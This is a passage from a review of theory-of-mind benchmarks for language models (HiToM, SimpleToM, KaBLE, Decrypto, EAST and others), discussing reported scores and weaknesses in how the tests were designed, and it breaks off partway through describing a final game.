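HiToM's answer key is also inconsistent. The benchmark contains 600 different questions, each released twice with different prompts. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit which found that, for 138 questions, the two copies have different "correct" answers. None of these conflicts are at zero or first order, while 35 are at second order, 48 at third and 55 at fourth.

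The scores by order in Gong and colleagues' study fit 240 items per order, which suggests that they used both copies. A model that gives the same answer to both copies of a conflicting question is marked wrong on one of them, so it can score at most 1,062 out of 1,200 (0.885) overall and 185 out of 240 (0.771) at fourth order. o3's 0.838 at low effort was already close to the overall maximum. The errors in the key affect every model and effort level, so they can't explain why o3 got worse with more effort, but they make all the models look worse at higher orders than they are.

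The fourth-order questions are also easier than they sound. You et al. count how many distinct events a question requires one to consider, working through the named characters from the outermost inward. "Where does Lily think Sophia thinks the pepper is?" requires two, because Lily's move determines what Lily thinks and Sophia's earlier move determines what Lily thinks Sophia thinks. "Where does Sophia think Lily thinks the pepper is?" requires only one, because Sophia's move determines both. Of HiToM's 120 fourth-order questions, only three require four distinct events, and the average is about two. In 85% of the 120, the right answer is also either the object's real location or the answer to a shorter version of the question.

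A good fourth-order score on HiToM is weak evidence that a model can track four characters' beliefs separately, because it may have tracked only two of them correctly, or stopped early, and still named the right container.

### Newer models on old and new stories

Newer models do much better on HiToM. In *Mind the Perspective*, Lei, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested four of them on 400 selected questions. With chain-of-thought prompting, GPT-5.4 scored 77.8%, Gemini 3 Flash 92.3%, Qwen3.5-27B 90.5% and Gemma 4 76.0%. On fourth-order questions, Qwen3.5 still got 85% right and Gemini 84%.

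Lei and colleagues also developed RecToM, a method that constructs one character's view inside another's. For "Where does Lily think Sophia thinks the pepper is?", it first reduces the story to what Lily knows, which ends with the pepper in the pantry. It then reduces that version to what Sophia saw, which ends with the pepper in the bottle. Finally, the model answers an ordinary question about where the pepper is. Like thought-tracing, RecToM makes the model work out what each character could perceive.

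With RecToM, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5 answered every question correctly, and the other two models scored at least 98.5%. RecToM used about 6,600 tokens per question with GPT-5.4, compared with 600 for chain-of-thought prompting. GPT-5.4 scored 100% at low, medium and high reasoning effort, and Gemini's score rose from 97.3% to 98.5% with more effort. Longer reasoning evidently doesn't have to lower accuracy, at least when a procedure divides it into small steps.

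The perfect scores may be partly due to the selection of questions. When You and colleagues ran RecToM on all of HiToM with the released answers, it averaged 72.0% across four models, slightly below the 73.3% for chain-of-thought prompting. Gemini 3 Flash, the only model in both studies, scored 67.5% with RecToM on the full benchmark and 98.5% on the selected questions. The conflicting answers account for some of this difference, but a model could still score 88.5% despite them.

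You et al. then wrote new stories, called HopToM, in which answering an nth-order question requires n different events. When answering directly, GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro averaged 73.5% on first-order questions and 20.0% on fourth-order questions. People also found the questions hard, answering 6.7% correctly at fourth order, although they could not reread the stories while answering.

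Many of the models' errors came from following too few levels of belief, as GPT-4's had in 2023. For Gemma 4, three quarters of the wrong fourth-order answers were correct answers to a version of the question with fewer levels. The researchers hid individual paragraphs from the model and found that these answers usually depended most on the paragraph that settled the simpler question.

Thinking helped most where Gong and colleagues had seen R1's score fall sharply. On the written narratives in HopToM, the same four models averaged 39.3% at fourth order with chain-of-thought prompting and 60.5% with thinking enabled. At fifth order, the average rose from 34.8% to 57.9%. These gains show that long reasoning can help models with deeply nested beliefs, though about two in five answers were still wrong. They don't prove that R1's low score came from the output cap, because these models are newer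 than R1 and the stories are different.

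## False beliefs that must be used or acknowledged

The questions in HopToM name everyone whose beliefs the model has to consider, but in everyday situations a model has to notice unprompted what people don't know. To predict what a shopper will do next, for example, it has to realise that she doesn't know what is in the can she has picked up. The SimpleToM benchmark tests whether models take such ignorance into account when they predict and judge what people do. Another benchmark, KaBLE, tests whether they acknowledge a false belief that a user has just stated.

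### Mary and the mouldy chips

For *SimpleToM* (2024), Gu, Tafjord and colleagues had chat models write 3,600 stories of two sentences each, and kept the 1,147 that passed every check by three human annotators. The first sentence states a fact that one character has no way of knowing, and the second describes what that character does. In one story, some of the chips in a can of Pringles are mouldy, and Mary, who is shopping in a supermarket, takes the can to the checkout. Each story has three questions with two possible answers:

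1. Awareness: is Mary likely to know about the mould? (No.)
2. Prediction: will she pay for the chips or report the mould? (She will pay.)
3. Judgement: she paid for the chips. Was that reasonable? (Yes.)

The stories avoid words like "see" and "notice", so the model has to infer that nobody can look through a closed can. The other two answers follow from that.

A model that predicts Mary will report the mould makes an egocentric error, because she would have to act on information that only the model was given. Calling her purchase unreasonable makes the same error in assigning blame, because it faults her for ignoring something she couldn't have known.

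The revised paper covers 21 models. The table shows the percentage correct for some of them. Guessing would score 50%, and the margin of error is at most 3 points.

| Model | Awareness | Prediction | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| GPT-4.5-preview | 97.0 | 67.8 | 26.7 |
| o1 | 98.6 | 58.8 | 32.5 |
| o1, high effort | 98.7 | 60.2 | 33.3 |
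| o3-mini | 85.4 | 66.8 | 41.3 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |

The first three are chat models. The models' accuracy varied widely between types of story and was much higher when the hidden fact concerned a health product, so GPT-4o probably took the character's view in some situations and its own in others, even though its prediction score looks like guessing. Its judgement score is too far below 50% to be guesswork. People who answered the questions for 50 of the stories were far more consistent across the three types.

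GPT-4o scores 46 points lower on predicting what a character will do than on recognising the character's ignorance (awareness). The gap is 40 points for o1, 34 for GPT-5, 24 for R1 and 12 for o1-preview. But it is only 29 points for the chat model GPT-4.5-preview, less than for o1 or GPT-5, so reasoning models don't always have a smaller gap than chat models. Reasoning models have a clearer advantage on judgement, where GPT-4.5-preview scores 70 points below its awareness score, compared with 66 for o1, 59 for GPT-5, 36 for o1-preview and 32 for R1.

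o1-preview also did much better than o1, its successor. Gu and colleagues suggest that o1-preview benefits from a long reasoning process in which it may question itself, but this leaves the later drop unexplained. Raising o1's effort setting made almost no difference.

In every SimpleToM story, the character lacks the crucial information, so the benchmark can't detect whether a model wrongly attributes false beliefs to informed characters. Gu and colleagues left out informed characters because a model can predict their behaviour correctly from its own knowledge. That is a good reason to include uninformed characters, but informed ones would still have been a useful check.

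o1 shows why the check matters. On ParaphrasedToMi, it treated characters as mistaken far too often, whereas here it let 41% of the characters act on facts they couldn't know. Its readiness to see false beliefs seems to depend on how closely a story resembles the standard test with a moved object.

### Reminders and chains of thought

Gu and colleagues also tried changing the prompt to help some of the chat models. In one version, they asked the model to think step by step. In another, they added a sentence telling it to think carefully about what each person is or isn't aware of. In a third, they included the model's own answer to the awareness question as a reminder.

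| Help | GPT-4o, prediction | GPT-4o, judgement | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prediction | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.5 | 15.3 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| Step by step | 62.8 | 39.2 | 77.2 | 39.4 |
| Reminder | 82.8 | 42.2 | 96.9 | 84.1 |
| Step by step, with the sentence about awareness | 87.4 | 86.7 | 92.7 | 77.8 |
| Reminder and the sentence about awareness | 93.5 | 94.7 | 96.9 | 96.5 |

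One example from GPT-4o shows why the general request achieves so little. A venomous snake is hidden in Emily's toolbox, and a neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox towards the community garden. The model must predict whether the neighbour will offer to help or will keep away and alert animal control. Reasoning step by step, GPT-4o considered what the neighbour would do "upon knowing or suspecting" that there was a snake, and chose animal control. When the prompt included the sentence about awareness, it noted that the neighbour didn't know about the snake and chose the offer of help.

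GPT-4o worked out what the neighbour knew only when the prompt raised the question. In Wagner and colleagues' terms, the difficulty is deciding that another mind matters, and a longer chain of thought doesn't help if it doesn't cover what that person knows or believes.

The comparison with reasoning models supports this. With the general request, GPT-4o does about as well as o1 and GPT-5 without help. With the added sentence, it scores higher than every reasoning model on both prediction and judgement. Gu and colleagues didn't give the reasoning models the same help, so we don't know whether the added sentence would also raise o1 to around 90%.

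The scores may overstate how often models lose track of what people know. The wrong option is usually the responsible action, such as reporting the mould or keeping away from the snake. A model trained to recommend safe behaviour could choose that option as advice, without judging what the character knows.

The judgement question is also ambiguous, since buying mouldy food is a poor choice in one sense even if the buyer is blameless. Gu and colleagues tried other wordings on three chat models, and accuracy never exceeded 30%. But they still asked whether the behaviour was reasonable, wrong or irresponsible, without adding "given what she knew".

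Other researchers have since taken up the gap. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) summarises the original result as scores below 50% on prediction and below 25% on judgement. That describes GPT-4o, but none of the reasoning models fits both figures. *DialToM* (2026) cites a second benchmark with a similar gap between inferring mental states and predicting behaviour. (It is called RecToM, like Lei and colleagues' unrelated method.)

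### Testing GPT-4o's consistency

Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) argue in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* that correct answers are not enough to show a theory of mind. They say a real one should work the same way in situations that differ only on the surface, and that its predictions should fit its explanations.

In the first task, ContainerWorld, a character stands next to a closed box, with a covered basket about 50 steps away. Each container holds apples, oranges or both. The character can't see inside but has beliefs about the contents, and likes or dislikes each fruit. GPT-4o has to predict which container the character will open.

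The second task, MovieWorld, has the same logical structure but replaces fruit with film genres and walking with waiting. At a foreign film festival, one film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90, and the character has beliefs about whether each is an action film, a romance or both. Each of the 243 combinations of beliefs, tastes and actual contents in one task has an exact counterpart in the other.

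On both tasks, GPT-4o's predictions best matched a simple model of human reasoning that weighs beliefs, desires and costs, though the match was weaker for the films. Its predictions on the two tasks correlated only moderately (r = 0.48, where 1 is a perfect correlation). When GPT-4o inferred mental states from actions, its inferences about beliefs correlated fairly strongly between the tasks (0.78), but its inferences about desires hardly correlated (0.18).

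The consistency test runs the reasoning in both directions. Suppose GPT-4o explains a walk to the basket by inferring that the character dislikes oranges and thinks the box contains only oranges. If it is then told about a character with that taste and that belief, it should predict a walk to the basket. Muchovej and colleagues checked this in two ways:

- The strict test used Bayes' rule to calculate, from GPT-4o's own predictions, how likely each mental state should be after a given action. It then compared the results with GPT-4o's direct inferences.
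- The lenient test asked only whether the inferred mental state would lead GPT-4o to predict the original action.

GPT-4o fell short of near-perfect consistency on both tests. Muchovej and colleagues conclude that its predictions and inferences are unrelated, but the results show only that they don't match closely. They deliberately set no human benchmark, so it is unclear how consistent people would be. Someone might walk 50 steps for a favourite fruit but not wait an extra 85 minutes for a favourite kind of film, and that difference wouldn't be a flaw.

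The study included no reasoning models. The researchers ran GPT-4o in November 2024 and took its answers from its next-word probabilities, so it could not reason before answering. They expect other language models to perform similarly, but a reasoning trace could in principle let a model check its prediction against its explanation.

Newer models still give inconsistent answers on a different test. According to the LessWrong post *Frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief*, GPT-5.5 scored 67.4 on a measure that requires correct answers to every version of a question about the same belief. People scored 87.5, and the best model of 2023 scored 12.3.

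### Telling a model what you believe

In SimpleToM, a character lacks a fact that the story supplies, whereas in KaBLE the user holds the mistaken belief and the model has learned the truth in training. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) introduced KaBLE, which uses 1,000 statements, half of them true and half altered to make them false.

The first-person item has the form "I believe that p. Do I believe that p?", where p might be that cracking your knuckles will give you arthritis. The options are yes, no and undeterminable. The correct answer is always yes, even when p is false, because the user has just said that they believe it. The third-person version has the form "James believes that p. Does James believe that p?"

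*Nature Machine Intelligence* published a version covering 24 models in November 2025. Dolan (2025) reports in *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth and belief* that GPT-4o scored 98.2% on true first-person beliefs and 64.4% on false ones. DeepSeek-R1 fell from over 90% to 14.4%. Guessing among the three options would score 33%, so R1 systematically failed to confirm what users said they believed.

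R1 therefore did far worse than GPT-4o, though a comparison with V3 would better show the effect of its reasoning training. Suzgun and colleagues also tested o1, but Dolan gives its scores only for checking facts (94.4% on true statements and 98.2% on false ones), which is a different task. James Zou, the senior author, does say in Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025) that newer reasoning models still struggle to distinguish beliefs from facts.

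The third-person version of the task shows that models struggle mostly with the user's own false beliefs. Dolan reports that newer models averaged 95% on false beliefs attributed to someone else, but 62.6% on those stated in the first person. The claim and the question are the same in both cases, so a model that couldn't represent a false belief at all should fail on both.

Progress has also been uneven. According to Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), models older than GPT-4o were 15.5% less accurate on false third-person beliefs than on true ones, while newer models were only 1.6% less accurate. For first-person beliefs, the gap narrowed only from 38.6% to 34.3%.

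Small changes in wording also affect accuracy. When the question became "Do I really believe that p?", Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on false beliefs fell from 94.2% to 63.6%, even though Suzgun and colleagues' leaderboard scoring counts both "yes" and "undeterminable" as correct.

### Correcting the claim or misreading the user

A model that answers "no" may be correcting the user's belief rather than misunderstanding what the user believes. Developers train models to be accurate, and someone who tells a chatbot something false often benefits from a correction. Suzgun and colleagues suspect that such training causes the errors.

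Even a well-meant correction can leave the question unanswered. In Zou's example, a user says he believes that humans use only 10% of their brains and asks what fraction he believes we use. The answer is 10%, but ChatGPT explains that the figure is a myth. Carlos Carrasco-Farré, an outside expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The language models used by tools such as ChatGPT fail to identify...*, argues that a system should first register what the user believes and then check the fact if appropriate. The KaBLE prompt lets models write an explanation before choosing an option, so they could correct the claim and still answer "yes".

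A retest on newer models is good evidence for the objection. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, ran the first-person item on ten open-weight models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3.5 families. They also replaced "believe" with 17 other expressions. The models were 28 points more accurate on true claims than on false ones with "believe", and 50 points more accurate with "vaguely remember". With "seriously doubt", they were 14 points more accurate on false claims.

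They then added one of three sentences to the prompt. These are the average scores on false claims for "believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain":

| Added sentence | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 48.3% |
| The model must check the facts | 37.2% |
| The model may check the facts | 56.8% |
| Its job is not to check the facts | 80.7% |

In a test with "yes" as the first option, ruling out fact-checking raised Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B's accuracy from 33% to 96% and Llama 3.3 70B's from 93% to 100%. Nguyen and Salim call the problem task confusion, meaning that the models answer whether the claim is true instead of whether the user believes it. Part of the gain may come from a clearer question, since all three sentences mention "the user's stated belief" and even the one permitting fact-checking raised accuracy by 8.5 points.

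The models' written reasoning often shows the confusion. In one example, a user says he supposes that Pope Urban III called the First Crusade to recover the Holy Land from Buddhist rule, then asks whether he supposes it. Gemma 3 12B first said the question was whether the statement is true. It then pointed out that the pope was Urban II and that the Holy Land was under Muslim rule, and answered "no".

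In a sample of 9,000 chains of thought, about 43% checked the facts in this way. On false claims, the chains that did so led to the right answer 25.1% of the time, compared with 75.8% for the rest. This association alone doesn't prove that fact-checking causes the errors, because some prompts may make both more likely, but the experiment with the added sentences supports a causal link.

Nguyen and Salim also reduced the models' attention to the claim during answer generation. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on false beliefs rose from 59% to 71%, while its accuracy at judging the same kind of claim false fell only from 83% to 80%. The other nine models showed little or no benefit.

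Task confusion could also explain why R1 has one of the best results on SimpleToM and such a poor one on KaBLE. A SimpleToM story gives the model no reason to check a fact, because the mould exists only in the story. A KaBLE item contains a falsehood that can be checked, and R1's training rewarded correct answers to checkable problems. If so, R1's 14.4% should rise sharply when the prompt rules out fact-checking. Nguyen and Salim didn't test R1 or compare results with thinking on and off, so this prediction remains untested.

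## Word games between players who know different things

In KaBLE, the user states a belief outright and the model only has to repeat it. The rules of a game determine who knows what, but games are harder in one respect because each player has to take this into account at every move without a reminder.

Researchers have built two word games on this idea. In Decrypto, one player hears every hint but doesn't know the secret words. In EAST, two players try to choose the same word, sometimes without knowing who the other is.

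### A turn of Decrypto

*The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* (Lupu, Willi and Foerster, 2025) adapts the board game Decrypto for language models. Alice and Bob play as a team against Eve. Alice and Bob both know four numbered keywords, which stay the same for the whole game. Each turn, Alice receives a code of three different digits between 1 and 4 and gives one hint for each digit, in order. Bob and Eve both hear the hints and guess the code separately. Eve doesn't know the keywords, but everyone sees the correct code after each turn, so she can list the past hints for each number.

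On the third turn of one game, Alice's code is 2-3-4:

| Number | Keyword (Alice and Bob only) | Earlier hints (everyone) | New hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | star | sun, fame | |
| 2 | jazz | tempo | bass |
| 3 | thunder | lightning | Zeus |
| 4 | plane | wing, turbulence | takeoff |

Bob can see the keywords and guesses 2-3-4. Eve must rely on the earlier hints and guesses 1-3-4, which is right about "Zeus" and "takeoff" but assigns "bass" to the first keyword instead of the second. If she had connected "bass" with "tempo", she would have guessed the whole code. The second keyword will be easier for her next time, because its list now contains two musical hints.

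Eve wins if she cracks two codes or if Bob gets two wrong. Alice and Bob win if they last eight turns.

Alice therefore needs hints that make sense to someone who has the keywords and look unrelated to someone who doesn't. Synonyms are a poor choice because Eve can see that they are related without learning the keyword. In one game, the small model Llama 3.1 8B hinted at "house" with "dwelling", "abode", "mansion", "residence" and then "shelter".

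Bob also does better if he considers Eve. Suppose the hints are "fusion", "Zeus" and "pilot". Fusion could refer to stars or to a kind of jazz, so 1-3-4 and 2-3-4 both fit. Lupu and colleagues derive how an ideal Bob would choose between them. In its simplest form, the rule is:

weight of a code = how well the hints fit it × (1 − Eve's chance of guessing it)

If Eve has a 60% chance of guessing 1-3-4 and a 20% chance of guessing 2-3-4, the two codes have weights of 0.4 and 0.8, and Bob should think 2-3-4 twice as likely. With 1-3-4 as her code, a careful Alice would have avoided these hints, because Eve would probably have cracked it. Bob is then reasoning about what Alice expects Eve to think, which is a second-order belief. (The full rule also allows for how carefully Alice chooses and how much each kind of mistake would cost on that turn.)

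### Three tests inside the game

Lupu and colleagues interrupted the game with questions about what the players thought. Two of their three tests adapt the Smarties test, which Alison Gopnik and Janet Astington described in 1988. A child opens a Smarties box and finds pencils inside. The experimenter then asks what the child had thought was in the box, or what another child would think was in it before opening it.

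In Decrypto, the keywords take the place of the pencils. On every turn except the first, Eve answers three separate questions:

- Question A asks her to guess the four keywords.
- Question B reveals the keywords and asks what she thought they were before.
- Question C reveals the keywords and asks what a second interceptor would have thought they were.

The researchers kept only the turns where Eve answered question A incorrectly. On those turns, question B tests whether she recognises her own earlier mistake, and question C tests whether she can attribute a false belief to another listener.

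Both tests have a weak and a strong version. Eve passes the weak one if her answer differs from the real keywords, and the strong one if she repeats her answer to A. Suppose she guessed "celebrity, music, storm, bird" in A and answers "celebrity, rhythm, storm, bird" in B. She passes the weak version, since she knows that she hadn't worked out the keywords, but fails the strong one because she changed "music" to "rhythm".

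Most of the models did well on the weak version, and none scored above 10% on the strong one. The second result is less bad than it sounds, because the strong version is hard. The three questions are independent, so the model can't look up what it answered in A and has to reconstruct what it would have guessed. It also has to get all four words right, whereas a child in the Smarties test has to recall only one. A model that reproduced each word 56% of the time, independently of the others, would reproduce the whole list only 10% of the time.

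The strong version is even harder to justify for C. A second interceptor might well have guessed different words from Eve, so a prediction that differs from her own guess isn't necessarily a mistake. Scores on the strong version are evidence that models don't reconstruct their guesses consistently, but only limited evidence about whether models can attribute a false belief to somebody else. The weak version doesn't settle that either, because almost any wrong list would pass it.

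### Predicting Eve's guess

The third test is about perspective taking. After Alice gives her hints, the researchers ask her to predict Eve's guess. An egocentric Alice will find her own hints obvious and expect Eve to crack the code.

Eve cracked it on about 52% of turns. Four of the five models in this experiment, all but Llama 3.1 70B, predicted that she would do so on nearly every turn.

Lupu and colleagues treat this gap as a failure to reason from Eve's perspective, but the two percentages alone don't prove it. Alice has to name a single code. If Eve has a 52% chance of guessing correctly on a turn, Alice's best prediction is the correct code, even if she understands Eve's position perfectly. Similarly, a forecaster who must predict either rain or no rain, and knows that the chance of rain is 52% every day, should predict rain every day.

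The first turn is a much cleaner test because Eve has no earlier hints to compare with the new ones. She can only pick one of the 24 possible codes at random, so her chance of success is about 4%. Lupu and colleagues' other games between language models usually lasted about four turns. If the same was true here, roughly a quarter of all turns were first turns, and a model that predicted success on nearly every turn must have made this mistake regularly.

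The printed examples show how the mistake happens. They come from the first turn of a game with the keywords "hill", "library", "material" and "marriage", in which the code was 1-4-3. The prompt told Alice to think step by step about what information Eve had. Llama 3.1 70B, which had given the hints "slope", "wedding" and "fabric", concluded that without the keywords Eve's guess was "likely to be a random sequence", and predicted 2-3-4. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking began its list of what Eve knew by mistakenly including the four keywords. It then reasoned correctly from that premise that she would guess 1-4-3.

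OpenAI's o1 made the same mistake, so the researchers added a reminder that Eve did not know the keywords or even which words were possible. o1 then acknowledged this, but still described her working out "hill", "marriage" and "material" from the hints and turning them into 1-4-3 by "some consistent numbering system". Even if Eve guessed all three words correctly, she could not know their numbers on the first turn. Lupu and colleagues write that their results hold up with the reminder, but they support this with only one answer from o1 and give no rates, so the reminder may still have helped on other turns or with other models.

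They also count how often Alice's prediction matched Eve's actual guess. Llama did worse on this measure than the other four models, although it was the only one that described Eve's position correctly. This is because Alice can be right about 52% of the time without considering Eve, simply by always naming the real code, which Eve cracks that often. If Alice correctly regards Eve's guess as random, she can hardly ever predict it. A better test would be to ask Alice how likely Eve is to crack the code, then compare those estimates with how often Eve succeeds on early and late turns.

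Lupu and colleagues' second criticism of the four models doesn't depend on any of this. If Alice expects Eve to crack the code, she should choose different hints. The models predicted that the hints they had given would fail, so they apparently hadn't considered Eve when choosing them.

### Whether older models did better

The abstract of the 2026 conference version of *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* repeats a striking claim from the original, that reasoning models are significantly worse at these tests than their older counterparts. The original paper's comparison includes two chat models, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o, and three reasoning models:

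- Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking
- o1 at high effort
- DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B

The claim depends almost entirely on Llama. On the weak versions of the two Smarties tests, Llama was only slightly ahead of the newer models, and all five did badly on the strong versions. On perspective taking, GPT-4o, also an older chat model, made the same mistake as the reasoning models by expecting Eve to crack the code on nearly every turn. Only one of the two chat models avoided this mistake, which is too little evidence to show that reasoning models are worse as a group.

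GPT-4o's result also means that the explanation Lupu and colleagues suggest can't be the whole one. They suspect that reinforcement learning on checkable problems rewards a model for always reaching a definite answer. A model with this habit might invent an answer on the first turn, when there is no definite answer to reach. This fits what o1 wrote, but GPT-4o made the same kind of prediction and is not a reasoning model.

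The experiment doesn't compare reasoning with no reasoning, because the instructions told every model to think step by step before answering, and Llama and GPT-4o wrote out their reasoning too. Claude's extended thinking was also short. It averaged about 500 tokens per turn, roughly what Lupu and colleagues report as typical for a model's answer to one prompt. The models rarely came close to the output limit, so it is unlikely to have caused the errors, though it may have done so in the HiToM experiments. Running Claude 3.7 with its thinking off would have been more informative than the comparison with Llama.

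Others have reported this result too broadly. Van Duijn and colleagues, for example, write that reasoning models perform even worse than older models on Decrypto, but they don't separate the three tests from the game itself, in which reasoning models often did better.

### Playing with people

To see how well models understand human hints, Lupu and colleagues recorded ten games in which two people played as Alice and Bob. They then replayed the games with a model in Bob's place, keeping the human hints. In a second set of replays, a model took Eve's place. A game ended after two misunderstandings, so the worst possible total for ten games is 20. The models' figures are averages over three runs.

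| Player | As Bob: misunderstandings | As Bob: games won | As Eve: codes cracked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human (original games) | 11 | 40% | |
| Claude 3.7, extended thinking | 12.7 | 17% | 14.0 |
| GPT-4o | 17.3 | 3% | 10.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 18.7 | 7% | 15.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 18.7 | 3% | 8.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 19.7 | 0% | 10.7 |

Claude was the best partner for the human Alices by a wide margin. It had almost as few misunderstandings as the original human Bobs, though it won fewer games. Claude and R1 were the best at cracking human codes. Llama was the only model that described Eve's position correctly, but it was the weakest of these five as Eve and no better than R1 as Bob.

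The reasoning models' advantage doesn't extend to every model or role. R1 misunderstood slightly more hints than GPT-4o did, and a smaller related model misunderstood more than Llama did. Ten games is also a very small sample, and the researchers don't regard their players as representative of people in general.

Even a clear win would not prove that a model takes other players' perspectives. If Alice's hint for "thunder" is "AC/DC", Bob can decode it just by knowing that AC/DC recorded a song called "Thunderstruck". Lupu and colleagues tested two simple programs that choose and decode hints by measuring how similar words are, without modeling other players. When Alice and Bob use the same table of similarities, Bob decodes every hint correctly, and pairs of these programs outperform teams of language models. With human hints, however, both programs lost every game to misunderstandings, because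 people associate words differently. The first-turn predictions are therefore Decrypto's best evidence about perspective taking.

### Choosing the same word

*Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) uses a game, EAST, that removes most of the need for clever associations. Two copies of a model each play a person with a given profession. Both see the same four words, in random order, and win if they choose the same one. They can't communicate, so they need a Schelling point, a choice that each player expects the other to find obvious.

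When the players are a tailor and a surgeon, the words are "fabric", "scalpel", "stitches" and "bicycle". The best choice depends on what the players know about each other:

| What the players know | Expected choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Each knows the other's profession | stitches | It is the only word that suits both professions. |
| The tailor knows the surgeon's profession, but the surgeon doesn't know the tailor's | scalpel | The surgeon's profession is the only one that both know. |
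| Neither knows the other's profession | bicycle | It is the only word that has nothing to do with either profession. |

The instructions tell both players exactly who knows what, and that the other player knows this too. A model therefore only has to use this information, whereas with the closed can of Pringles in SimpleToM it had to infer what someone didn't know.

Two entirely egocentric players would always lose, because the tailor would choose "fabric" and the surgeon "scalpel" in all three conditions. In the one-sided condition, the surgeon's egocentric choice happens to be the right one, so only the tailor has to choose a different word. Both players have to choose a different word when neither knows the other's profession.

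Rocca and colleagues tested 14 models: Gemini 3.1 Pro, the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, eight open Gemma models from Google and four other open models with between 7 and 14 billion parameters. Each model played ten pairs of professions under all three conditions with each of three prompts, for 90 games per model and 1,260 in total. The researchers told the model only to choose in the direct prompt, to reason before choosing in the step-by-step prompt, and, in the perspective prompt, to reason about what the other player would do, given what each knew about the other.

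### Success and failure in EAST

The researchers counted a game as a full success only if both players chose the expected word. If the tailor and the surgeon know each other's professions and both choose "scalpel", they win, but perhaps by luck. Two players choosing at random would agree on a word in one game out of four and both choose the expected word in one out of sixteen.

Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in nearly every game in the first two conditions, regardless of the prompt. Most other models failed to agree on the expected word in more than half of the games when the players knew each other's professions. In the one-sided condition, their success rates were around 20% to 30%, mostly because the player who knew more chose the word for their own profession or the one that suited both. That player did not account for the fact that the other had no reason to choose either word.

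The games were hardest when neither player knew the other's profession. With the direct and step-by-step prompts, nearly all the models failed, and even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled. With the perspective prompt, most models scored between 10% and 30%. In the great majority of failed games, at least one player made an egocentric choice.

One tailor assumed in its reasoning trace that the other player was "also a tailor", which made "fabric" look like a safe choice. Another reasoned that "fabric" was a strong focal point because it was central to a tailor's work, without considering the other player. In the one-sided condition, a third tailor asserted that the surgeon knew about the tailoring, although the instructions said the opposite.

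Asking for reasoning didn't help all the models. Both reasoning prompts tended to reduce lucky matches and sometimes increased full successes, but only the most capable models regularly reasoned their way to the right choice. Weaker models often reasoned about the other player when asked to, but misjudged what that player knew. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemma 4 31B gave reasoning that consistently agreed with the instructions.

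Gemini 3.1 Pro needed the perspective prompt, much as GPT-4o needed the added sentence about awareness in SimpleToM. Claude's first-turn error in Decrypto is different, because Claude made it even though the prompt had already drawn attention to Eve's information.

Rocca and colleagues also found many games in which the players chose different words even though the traces described both players' knowledge correctly. This may be the same gap that SimpleToM found between knowing something and using it. It may also happen simply because the expected word isn't always the obvious one.

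"Bicycle" is a sensible choice for two strangers because it is the odd one out. But a stranger could also choose "stitches" because it connects "fabric" and "scalpel". In the game between a construction worker and a dentist, the supposedly unrelated word is "apple", which a dentist might well associate with teeth. Rocca and colleagues haven't yet tested people, so nobody knows how often two humans would agree on these words. They describe the study as a pilot and plan to check the word lists more strictly. The ten pairs aren't fully independent, since two of them pair a tailor with a surgeon and use almost the same words.

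Gemini 3.1 Pro had a further advantage because it wrote the scenarios, and a model may find it easier to guess the intended word if another copy of it chose the list. Gemini also judged the reasoning traces, including its own. This can't have affected how often the players matched, but it does affect the findings about which models reasoned coherently and which errors they made.

### Why EAST doesn't isolate reasoning

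Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead may not come from trained reasoning. Rocca and colleagues describe it as a reasoning model, but it is also the most capable model in the study in other ways, and most of the others are small. The only other model they associate with reasoning training is DeepSeek-R1 14B, and they didn't test the chat model it was built from.

The three prompts don't provide a clean comparison of answers with and without reasoning either. The direct prompt told the model to output only its chosen word, but a reasoning model may still have reasoned internally, as in the spatial benchmarks. Rocca and colleagues used each model's default settings and don't report whether built-in thinking was on, so Gemini may have reasoned a good deal to get its near-perfect results with the direct prompt. If so, its failures when neither player knew the other's profession happened despite that reasoning.

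Each model also played only with a copy of itself. Two copies share the same associations and may agree for that reason, as the word-similarity programs did in Decrypto. But a weak model also always has a weak partner. If each player makes the right choice half the time, independently of the other, the pair succeeds in only a quarter of games. Pairing each model with a fixed partner that always made the expected choice would show more directly how often the model gets its own part right. Isolating the effect of reasoning would require comparing the same model with and without reasoning, as researchers have done with a simpler game of asking, telling and passing.

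## A game of asking, telling and passing, with reasoning on and off

In *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, Ackerman (2026) designed this game to test whether models can act on what people know instead of just describing it. Each turn is a short story about people entering and leaving a room, followed by one choice. The study includes comparisons of the same model weights with reasoning on and off. Unlike most other benchmarks, it also tests whether a model notices that its own information may be out of date.

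### The rules and two scenarios

The model plays A, with B as its teammate and C and D as opponents. The room has several containers, such as a bag, a box and a basket, and each holds at most one object. Players in the room see everything that happens there, but nobody can look inside a container. Players outside know only who enters or leaves. At the end of the story, the prompt names a player who will have to say what is in one of the containers. The model then has three options:

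- Ask a player what is in a container, for half a point.
- Tell a player what is in a container, truthfully or not, also for half a point.
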